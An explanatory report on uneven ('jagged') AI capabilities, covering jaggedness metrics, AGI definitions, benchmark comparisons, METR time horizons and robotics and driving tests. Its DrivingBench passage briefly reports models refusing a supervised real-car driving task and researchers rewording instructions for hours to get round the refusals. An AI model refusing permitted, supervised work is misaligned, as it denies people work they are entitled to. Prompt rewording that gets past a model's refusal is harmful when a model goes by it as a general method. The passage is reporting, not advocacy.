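# Uneven progress in AI: why gains in one capability need not carry over to others

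## What it means for progress to be uneven

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. A system can reach a specialist's level in one field and still make mistakes in another that few adults would make. Researchers call this uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses "jagged".

The usual illustration of uneven progress compares AI's results in competition mathematics with its ability to read analog clocks. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think achieved a gold-medal score of 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly competition for the world's strongest school students. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best model in March 2026 read only about half the clocks correctly on the ClockBench test, against about 90% for people. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the contrast describes the field rather than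 a single model. The clock figure is probably out of date. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the time in generated images because of their ClockBench results, but also checked both against a purpose-built clock reader and human annotators.

### Levels, rates and transfer

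"Progress is uneven" can mean three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Uneven progress can be a claim about levels, meaning that at a given moment a system is much better at some skills than at others. The olympiad and clock examples are evidence only for this claim. Skills such as clock reading and geometry have no natural common unit, so comparing them requires a standard, and the usual one is human performance. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of a human population. Under this definition, a model that was worse than people at everything by the same margin would count as smooth.

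Uneven progress can also mean that some skills improve faster than others over a period. Comparing current skill levels does not show this, because the weakest skill may be improving fastest, in which case the unevenness is shrinking. Stanford HAI records a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3% accuracy on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. In the same report, robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, but that score alone does not show how fast they will improve.

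The most consequential claim is about transfer, which is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. Transfer can be positive, zero or negative. The claim that gains in one capability do not carry over to others is a causal claim that transfer is near zero. Testing it requires something like an experiment, in which researchers measure the same model before and after a known amount of training, using tasks that the training left out. The other two claims, that skills sit at different levels and that they improve at different speeds, do not settle whether transfer occurs. Both could be true even if all training on mathematics improved every other skill a little. A company could also train every skill separately, with no transfer, and still produce a model with an even profile by spreading its effort well. Researchers therefore cannot determine whether transfer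 occurred just by checking whether scores rise together or drift apart.

Another distinction is between gaps across domains, as with geometry and clocks, and gaps within one domain. Users can learn to live with the first kind by learning which domains a model handles badly. The second kind, local unevenness, is harder to live with because the model succeeds and fails at tasks that look nearly the same. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school-level word problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the altered version mentions that five of them were smaller than average. This does not change the total, yet every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such variants. Those models are now old, but the example shows that a correct answer to one problem can be a poor guide to whether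 a model will solve a similar one.

### How developers train and test a language model

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models, which are trained in stages that explanations of unevenness often refer to.

In pre-training, the first stage, developers take an enormous body of text (web pages, books, video transcripts) and present it to a neural network in pieces, each with the next word missing. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "she put the kettle on to make some", a good network gives "tea" a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. A separate training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the actual next word more probable. A vast number of these adjustments produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not dependably answer questions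 or follow instructions.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests together with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Companies also pay people to pick the best of several responses and use those choices for further training, as The Yale Review describes.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require anyone to write example answers. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the final result, and training makes whatever led to a correct result more likely next time. The Indian Express explains that a system can learn which methods lead to the right answer by working through thousands of mathematics problems. The technique needs an automatic check, which is available for arithmetic and computer code but not for a condolence letter. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT and RLVR may both increase unevenness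 by pushing a model towards specific goals. They say this is worth measuring but do not test it.

Researchers compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, consists of more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. A benchmark score is evidence of a capability, meaning what a system can do under stated conditions, but it may not reflect that capability accurately. One cause is contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which The Yale Review considers a strong sign that the earlier problems were in its training data.

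The other complication is the harness, the software that gives a model its task, manages its memory and runs its tools. A model that cannot reliably multiply long numbers can still return the right product if its harness includes a calculator. A gap between two skills may therefore come from the model or from its harness, so Morris and colleagues treat the model and the whole system as separate things to measure.

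### Where the idea comes from

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that machines could far surpass people at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. As Morris and colleagues summarize it, high-level reasoning turned out to need little computation compared with low-level perception. Perception seems easy to people because they do it without effort, but that ease was a bad guide to what would be easy for a machine.

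The word "jagged" entered discussions of AI through a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland III, Ethan Mollick and colleagues circulated *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published a peer-reviewed version in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). Each consultant first did a task unaided to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to one of three conditions: no AI, access to GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, or the same access plus an introduction to writing good prompts.

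About half the consultants (385) worked on tasks that the researchers had tested beforehand and chosen to be within GPT-4's abilities. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and develop the idea in 18 steps, which included segmenting the market and writing a press release and a staff memo. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster on average. On a ten-point scale, human graders gave the unaided group an average of 4.4 and the two AI groups 5.7 and 5.9.

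The other 373 consultants got a business case designed to be outside GPT-4's range. They had to use a spreadsheet of a company's figures and notes from interviews with insiders to decide which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and the material. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. On average, the two AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the unaided group. They also finished sooner, and graders rated their recommendations as more coherent, at 6.9 and 7.3 compared with 5.9 for the unaided group.

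The researchers picked the second task because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result shows that such tasks existed in everyday consulting work but not how common they were. The result concerns people working with the model rather than the model alone. It also covers only one early model at one point in time, so it does not show how fast abilities improve or whether gains in one carry over to others, and a current system might well solve the case. The most durable finding is that specialists doing familiar work could not reliably tell which tasks the model could handle.

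The phrase "jagged intelligence", now in general use, came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who posted it on 25 July 2024. His example was a model that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. A longer text of his, which survives in a repost titled *Jagged Intelligence*, adds models that recognise thousands of species of dogs or flowers but cannot tell whether two circles overlap. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the consultant study, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it. Karpathy was describing the model itself, a slight shift in meaning from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose jagged line separated tasks where AI helps people from tasks where it harms their work.

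### Whether people are any different

Karpathy also drew a contrast with humans. According to The Indian Express, he said people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities "are all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood".

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the idea of general intelligence is based on this observation. The correlation is loose at the extremes, and the blog essay *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that specific talents diverge sharply despite this general pattern. But because the correlation describes differences between people, it does not show that practising one skill improves another. More than a century of psychological research on that question has produced discouraging results.

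In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of paper shapes, then tested them on shapes of other sizes and forms. The improvement carried over only in part, even though the tasks were so similar. More recently, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises, all of which people have recommended for sharpening the mind in general. Learners improved at what they practised and sometimes at closely related skills. Benefits for distant skills were small, and near zero in the better-designed studies, which gave the comparison group another activity.

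These findings are consistent if we distinguish between levels of ability, rates of improvement and transfer between skills. A child's abilities improve together, plausibly because the whole brain matures and because school teaches many subjects at once. Neither cause requires that learning arithmetic improve reading. People, too, lack transfer between distant skills, so this lack cannot be what distinguishes AI systems from them.

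One difference that remains is that people share a set of basic skills. An olympiad medallist can read a clock because she learned to as a small child, like nearly everyone around her, and not because she studied geometry. People learn many such skills before they specialise, so an employer can safely assume them. A model has no such childhood, so it has an ordinary skill if its training data or rewards happened to cover it, or if enough carried over from something else it learned.

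The more serious difference between people and models is in how skills transfer to neighbouring tasks. People transfer skills poorly to very different tasks but usually well enough to similar ones. Someone who can solve the kiwi problem, for example, can usually still solve it with an irrelevant remark added. The Yale Review makes this contrast, noting that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but frequently does not in models. This claim about unevenness among similar tasks is a better version of Karpathy's point than the one he gives.

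Some of the contrast also comes from the definition. If unevenness means departure from the average human profile, then the average human is even by definition, and anything built differently will look uneven. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jaggedness is an "inherently anthropocentric concept" and that no single person is equally good at everything. A fair comparison would test whether a model departs further from the average than individual people do. The definition is still useful, because people decide what to trust a system with by analogy with other people. Unevenness relative to people also casts doubt on the idea that AI will become "human-level" on a single date. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up an argument by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that are superhuman in some applications and far below people in others. She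 rejects the assumption that progress runs in a line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence.

People who have built these systems disagree about whether the unevenness will last. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that the failures he listed were "not fundamental issues" and needed more work. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a problem he called very fundamental. Testing whether fixing one mistake also fixes similar ones, including those nobody had thought to train on, would help settle the disagreement. More examples of silly mistakes would not settle it, nor would evidence that developers have since fixed the old ones.

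## Measuring an uneven profile on a common scale

A model's scores of 90% on one benchmark and 60% on another are not enough to establish that its profile is uneven. If people score 95% and 65% on the same tests, the model is five points below them on both, and its profile is roughly even. If people score 60% and 90%, the model is thirty points above them on the first test and thirty points below on the second.

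Percentages also depend on how test makers set up the questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe two practices that change scores without changing the skill being tested. One is the multiple-choice format, which gives a model about 25% for guessing when there are four options. The other is bundling easy questions and giving a mark only when every answer in the bundle is right. If a model gets 95% of single sums right and its mistakes are independent, it would get only about 60% of ten-sum bundles right, although the arithmetic is no harder. Zhou and colleagues argue that 70% on one set of logical-reasoning benchmarks does not necessarily indicate more capability than 50% on another such set.

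A common scale therefore needs a reference point outside the test, which is usually human performance.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of this kind in January 2026. Their method turns a set of test scores into a profile, then reduces the profile to one number, the jaggedness index.

The method starts with a list of skills. A list of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, is grounded in psychology and has a manageable ten to twenty entries, but a good result on a memory test may not mean that a model is useful at work. Practical skills, such as coding and writing, are easier for users to interpret, but there are far more of them. ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue, lists about 14,000. Morris and colleagues also consider a list based on what people actually use AI for. It could help policymakers, but it would always be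 out of date and would change as AI changed the economy.

The researchers then set a human baseline by testing either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Experts are the better comparison for a skill like breaking into computer systems, where the average adult's score is nearly irrelevant. Neither the people nor the model can use tools such as calculators or search engines.

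The third step expresses each result as a distance from the human average. For a task on which the model scores x, people average μ, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how widely they spread), the formula is:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ))

The inner fraction is a z-score. A value of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average, which is better than about 84% of people if their scores follow a bell curve. The rest of the formula limits the z-score to between −C and C, and Morris and colleagues suggest a C of 3. Without this limit, one task on which a model is vastly better than people would outweigh all the others, and a task that no person can do could give an infinite value.

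The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's own z′ values across the N tasks in the profile, where z̄′ is their average:

J = √[(1/N) Σ(z′ − z̄′)²]

J is 0 if a model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same number of standard deviations on every task.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-problem mathematics contest for strong American school students. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

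| Model | Test | Human average | Human SD | Model's score | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's value in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. Its values in mathematics and visual reasoning average 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's values average 1.38, and its J is 0.91. The newer model gained 0.30 standard deviations in mathematics and 1.49 in visual reasoning, which lowered J by 0.60. Morris and colleagues interpret this drop as Gemini becoming smoother.

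### Problems with a single number

Morris and colleagues present these figures to illustrate the method and leave real measurements to later work. Extending the arithmetic slightly shows how much care those measurements would need.

With two tasks, J is always half the gap between the two z′ values, so it gives no more information than subtracting one from the other. With more tasks, J also depends on how many tests cover each skill. If the profile contained three mathematics tests, all with a z′ of 1.99, and the one visual test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would be 1.30 instead of 1.50, with no change in the model.

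The two human samples are also very different. Students have to do well in an earlier contest to enter the AIME, so Morris and colleagues call this an expert baseline. The ARC-AGI-1 figures come from ordinary adults. If ordinary adults sat the AIME, most would solve very few problems, and both Gemini models would probably reach the cap of 3. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. It would still fall from one model to the next, but each value would be at least a third higher. There are good reasons to choose either kind of sample, but when a profile mixes them, part of any gap between two skills reflects who took the tests.

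Test ceilings are a bigger problem for the trend. A perfect AIME score gives a z′ of 2.50 and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57, so a model with full marks on both would have a J of about 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 in mathematics, compared with 2.59 on the visual puzzles, so large further gains were bound to lower J. For J to stay at 1.50 after the improvement in visual reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro would have needed a z′ of 3.48 in mathematics, or about 18.4 points out of 15. Its visual reasoning did catch up on these two tests, but a harder mathematics test might have shown its mathematics improving as well.

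The cap hides differences at both extremes. A system four standard deviations above people on one task and forty above them on another gets a 3 for both, so its J is 0, which is meant to indicate a perfectly even profile. At the bottom, this affects skills that nearly everyone has. If people average 98% on a task with a standard deviation of one point, a model with 94% is four standard deviations below them and gets −3, and so does a model with 0%. J is least informative about these easy skills, which first drew attention to unevenness.

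Much of this is easier to judge if researchers publish every uncapped z-score, along with its human sample and highest possible value. Morris and colleagues also recommend comparing the benchmark profile with the one users perceive. A large difference could mean that people have trouble prompting the model, or that the benchmarks do not resemble the tasks people bring to it.

### Ten human abilities

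*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different human reference, a well-educated adult. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds such a person in both the breadth and the level of their cognitive skills. It measures this with ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

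| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This profile is more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none in memory storage, the ability to learn something new and retain it. Progress between the two models was also uneven. Reasoning rose by seven points, while memory retrieval, which includes not making things up, did not change. Both models are now old, so the table is better evidence of how the method works than of what current systems can do.

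Applying Morris and colleagues' idea to these columns shows the standard deviation across the ten abilities rising from about 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5. OpenAI's newer model therefore looks slightly less even than its predecessor, whereas Google's newer model looked more even in their comparison. The two results do not contradict each other, because they involve different companies, years and skills. The size of the change also means little, because the scale has a floor and a ceiling. The spread is zero when a system scores either nothing or full marks on every ability, so a system moving from 0 to 100 will usually become more uneven and then less so, even if nothing about its training changes.

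Because of the ceiling, a model that only just reaches the level of a well-educated adult in mathematics gets the same ten points as one that does research. This suits Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to know whether a model lacks any part of the human range of abilities. However, it means their profile shows a model's weaknesses better than its strengths.

The ten abilities may not be the right ones for measuring a machine. Psychologists have evidence that each ability underlies people's performance on many tasks. Zhou and colleagues doubt that this is true of every ability in AI, and mention working memory and processing speed as concepts that reveal little about AI systems. Some scores of zero also reflect a missing feature more than poor performance. GPT-4, for example, scored zero for auditory processing because it took no audio input.

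*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, credits the framework with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that no developer can pass by picking the areas where its system does well. It also notes that the framework requires a system to cover many domains but not to cope with new conditions. The definition leaves open whether succeeding only when prompted is enough.

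Hendrycks and colleagues specify a large collection of tasks instead of one fixed dataset, and anyone can check these tasks by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the framework harder to outgrow or train for, but two careful testers could get different totals.

### Scales of task demand

Zhou and colleagues start with what a question requires, whereas the two previous methods start with what people can do. They then infer a model's abilities from the questions it can answer. They wrote 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, where the task does not need the ability, to 5 and above. For instance, a story puzzle in which one character is wrong about where a marble is may be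 at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample and reach a consensus. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the consensus averaged 0.86.

To estimate one of a model's abilities, the researchers select the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, so it has an even chance of answering such questions correctly at level 4.3, a better chance on easier ones and a worse chance on harder ones.

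Llama's ability of 4.3 depends much less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If the researchers added hundreds of copies of each of the hardest questions, that percentage would drop below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level of difficulty and its ability would stay the same.

The estimate also does not depend on which other models were tested. The ADeLe Team, which created these scales, contrasts this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI derives from many models' combined results. That scale can shift as new models and benchmarks are added.

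Because questions and models are placed on the same scales, a profile can also explain failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. In the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues profiled, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, stood out in logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

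Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the question's demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They then paired unseen questions that the model got right with ones it got wrong, and checked how often the classifier gave the correctly answered question the higher chance. Random guessing would score 50%. The classifiers averaged 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on unseen tasks, and 75% on entirely unseen benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the full text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

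This is better evidence than the other two profiles have for their scales, because a wrong description of the tasks would not have predicted results on new tasks. It supports the demand ratings more directly than it supports the ability profiles, which the classifiers did not use. The drop on unseen benchmarks was also largest for the reasoning models, which are the closest of the 15 models to current systems.

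Comparing abilities within one profile requires a further assumption, that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another. Ceilings are also a problem here, though a milder one, because the scales have no upper limit but the supply of hard questions is limited. The best model in the study, o1, got 84% of all the questions right and still did well at level 5, so its highest ability scores depend on extending the curve beyond the data. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since this first version and is asking other researchers to help build newer versions.

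### Unevenness between similar tasks

A profile of abilities averages over many tasks, so it can miss local unevenness. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) use card games to measure something close to this local unevenness. Their program generates two-player betting games with hidden cards and new combinations of rules, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the solution. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. The researchers estimated each model's strength on each game from the chips it won, adjusting for the opponents it faced.

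They described every game by five features, which they measured with simple simulated players instead of the language models:

- how many different situations a player can face
- how much the choice of a move depends on hidden cards and later play
- how much it depends on who the opponent is
- how much a player gains from planning around its own cards
- how costly it is to miss the best move slightly

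For each model, the researchers leave out one game and fit a smooth surface to the model's strength on the other 49, with the five features as coordinates. They use the surface to predict the missing game and repeat this for all 50. If strength changes gradually from game to game, the predictions are close. If the model does far better or worse on one game than on others with similar features, the prediction for that game misses. The measure is the spread of these misses after subtracting the part that chance in the matches would produce:

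J_m = √max(0, variance of the misses − average squared standard error)

The unit is the spread of a game's payoffs when both players move at random, which keeps games with large payoffs from dominating. J_m is not a version of Morris and colleagues' J, despite the shared letter. A model that improves steadily as games become more complex has an uneven profile across them, but its J_m can be close to zero because the surface captures the pattern.

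Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest player, had by far the highest value at 0.35, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 at 0.17, GPT-5.4 at 0.12, GPT-6 Astra at 0.11 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.00. Shadarevian and colleagues state that they cannot resolve differences below about 0.1, so most of this ranking is too fine for their method. Astra's 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.18, and both it and Fable played only one opponent on most games.

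Tests on artificial data give another reason for caution. The researchers simulated a model whose strength followed a smooth curve, and the method still returned 0.11 because the surface did not follow the curve closely enough. The values for Astra and GPT-5.4 are therefore compatible with no local unevenness. The best-supported result is that Llama was erratic. When the researchers split the matches of the nine earlier models in half and analysed each half separately, Llama had the highest value both times, at 0.34 and 0.36.

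A low J_m can also mean there was little to explain. DeepSeek V3.1 had a J_m of only 0.05, yet its surface predicted nothing, because its strength hardly varied between games. The measure also compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether people would find the same games easy or hard.

"Similar" here means similar in five features, a looser standard than in the kiwi problem, whose two versions differ by a single remark. A miss may come from a sixth, unmeasured feature or from the opponents. In one easy three-card game, Astra's estimated strength was 0.95 chips below average, although it led the overall table. The gap could be due to chance, but the matches show how such a result can arise. Astra had worked out the theoretically correct strategy, which includes bluffing with the lowest card. Llama called every bluff, and Astra lost six chips each time.

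## Where current systems are strong and weak

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same long list of tests. A selection of the results shows how unevenly skills can improve from one model to the next.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Lost marks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
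| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work on a command line | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% | 26% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

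The last column divides Astra's gain by the marks Sol had lost, because Sol had more room to improve on some tests than on others. Astra recovered most of the lost marks in research mathematics but almost none in the life sciences, where it had forty points to gain. Anyone who looked only at the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number, would have seen almost no change, from 60.9 to 61.2. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testing company's own report, also lists both models at 61.

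These are mostly a developer's own figures on tests it chose to publish, and OpenAI's table has no human scores for these tests. A flat score does not always mean that a skill has stalled, because faulty questions may put some of the remaining marks out of reach. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in all nine of the widely used benchmarks it examined, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of GSM8K.

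Mathematics offers one direct comparison with people. Mathematicians have long tried to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within some fixed distance of each other, and to make that distance as small as possible. The smallest proven distance was 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186.

Cybersecurity scores vary a lot between similar tests. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, but Astra scored 100% on the first and 42.4% on the second. OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months, because the older ones might have been in the models' training data. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and Sol fell to 5.5% from 78.5% on the original. Such a drop could come from contamination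 (the older flaws appearing in training data), harder flaws or stricter scoring, and the published scores are not enough to tell which. Contamination is unlikely to explain the improvement from Sol to Astra, because Astra's lead was larger on the new flaws than on the old ones.

### Whether skills improve at the same speed

Two models from one company are a narrow basis for judging rates of improvement. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published by the research organisation METR in July 2025, makes a much broader comparison. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes on its own half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

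The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. If a model has a horizon of h and a task takes a person t minutes, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks β averages about 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete 77% of 25-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

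METR used nine existing benchmarks and ran almost no new experiments. It chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take humans and find public scores for many models. Where scores were available for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR estimated the horizon h and β together. Where it had only an overall percentage, it set β to 0.6 and found the h that would produce that percentage. It also corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

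Software, science questions and mathematics contests all had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. METR describes computer use as about two years behind, which is consistent with that gap, since a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years.

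Driving was the exception, with Tesla's driver-assistance system improving at a doubling time of about 20 months, compared with about three months for a mock version of the AIME. Over two years, performance would grow by a factor of 2.3 at the first rate and 256 at the second.

This is the best evidence for unequal rates, but unlike the others, the driving result concerns a system built for one purpose and comes from real use. METR also calculated it differently, from how long the car goes between failures. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because they are cheap to run and score and therefore easy to train on. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether AI improves slowly at driving in particular or whether real-world performance improves more slowly than test scores in every field.

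Benchmark evidence covers few of the skills that matter economically. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills the benchmarks mostly leave out. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make areas of slow progress look rarer than they are.

Time horizon is not a suitable measure for some skills. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taken literally, that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, so METR left video out of its main comparison.

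The numbers are from mid-2025, but METR (2026) repeated the general conclusion in a January 2026 note, writing that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Even a single domain is hard to measure precisely, since METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks still come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

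Computer use has improved a lot since then. METR had suggested that poor tools might explain part of the lag, because the OSWorld paper traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screen, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol 76.9%. The best OSWorld score in Stanford HAI's 2026 report was within six points of the human success rate of about 72%. Developers have since turned to a harder version, OSWorld 2.0. Astra scored 72.6% on it, but that score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it overstates how often the model completes them.

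### Acting in the physical world

A robot's success rate can depend heavily on the setting. Robotic manipulation reached 89.4% success on RLBench, a benchmark run in software simulation, according to Stanford HAI, while robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Because the tasks also differ, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of moving from simulation to reality, but it is a good reason not to rely on simulated scores to predict real-world performance.

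General-purpose models are now improving quickly at controlling robots in simulation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, and Fable 5.1, which is about two months older than Fable 5.2, scored 27.6%. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 also improved on robot tasks it was not explicitly trained on. That would be positive transfer, although the claim does not cover what related material the model was trained on.

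In September 2026, Aditya Ramabadran, Simon Mahns and Tobias Gessler's DrivingBench project had four general-purpose models drive a real car, a 2022 Toyota Corolla, around a course of cones in an empty car park. The fullest description is in *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. Each model received camera images, the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. It could look around, set a direction and speed, or stop. Open-source driver-assistance software turned its commands into steering, acceleration and braking.

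Astra failed on its first attempt. On its second, it completed the 134.7-metre route, which included left and right turns and a parking area, in 5 minutes 22 seconds. None of the others finished. Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, xAI's Grok 4.6 got 11% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 6%.

Astra's average speed was about 1.5 km/h, well below walking pace. A person driving at 10 km/h would need less than 50 seconds to cover the same distance. Mondo's *ChatGPT sjeo za volan Toyote Corolle*, a Bosnian news report that includes the team's own announcement, says that a model sometimes took 10 or 20 seconds to decide while the car kept moving. A person sat behind the wheel throughout with a foot over the brake. The models also often refused to drive after identifying the car as real, and the team spent hours rewording the instructions. A poor result could therefore come from caution, slow responses or bad driving,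 and a single completed run is little evidence of reliability.

Systems trained specifically for driving are far ahead of general models at that task. Waymo's driverless taxis reached about 450,000 trips a week across five American cities in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Whether driving counts as a strength of AI depends on whether one means the best specialized system or a general model that has learned other things.

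### Different models lead at different skills

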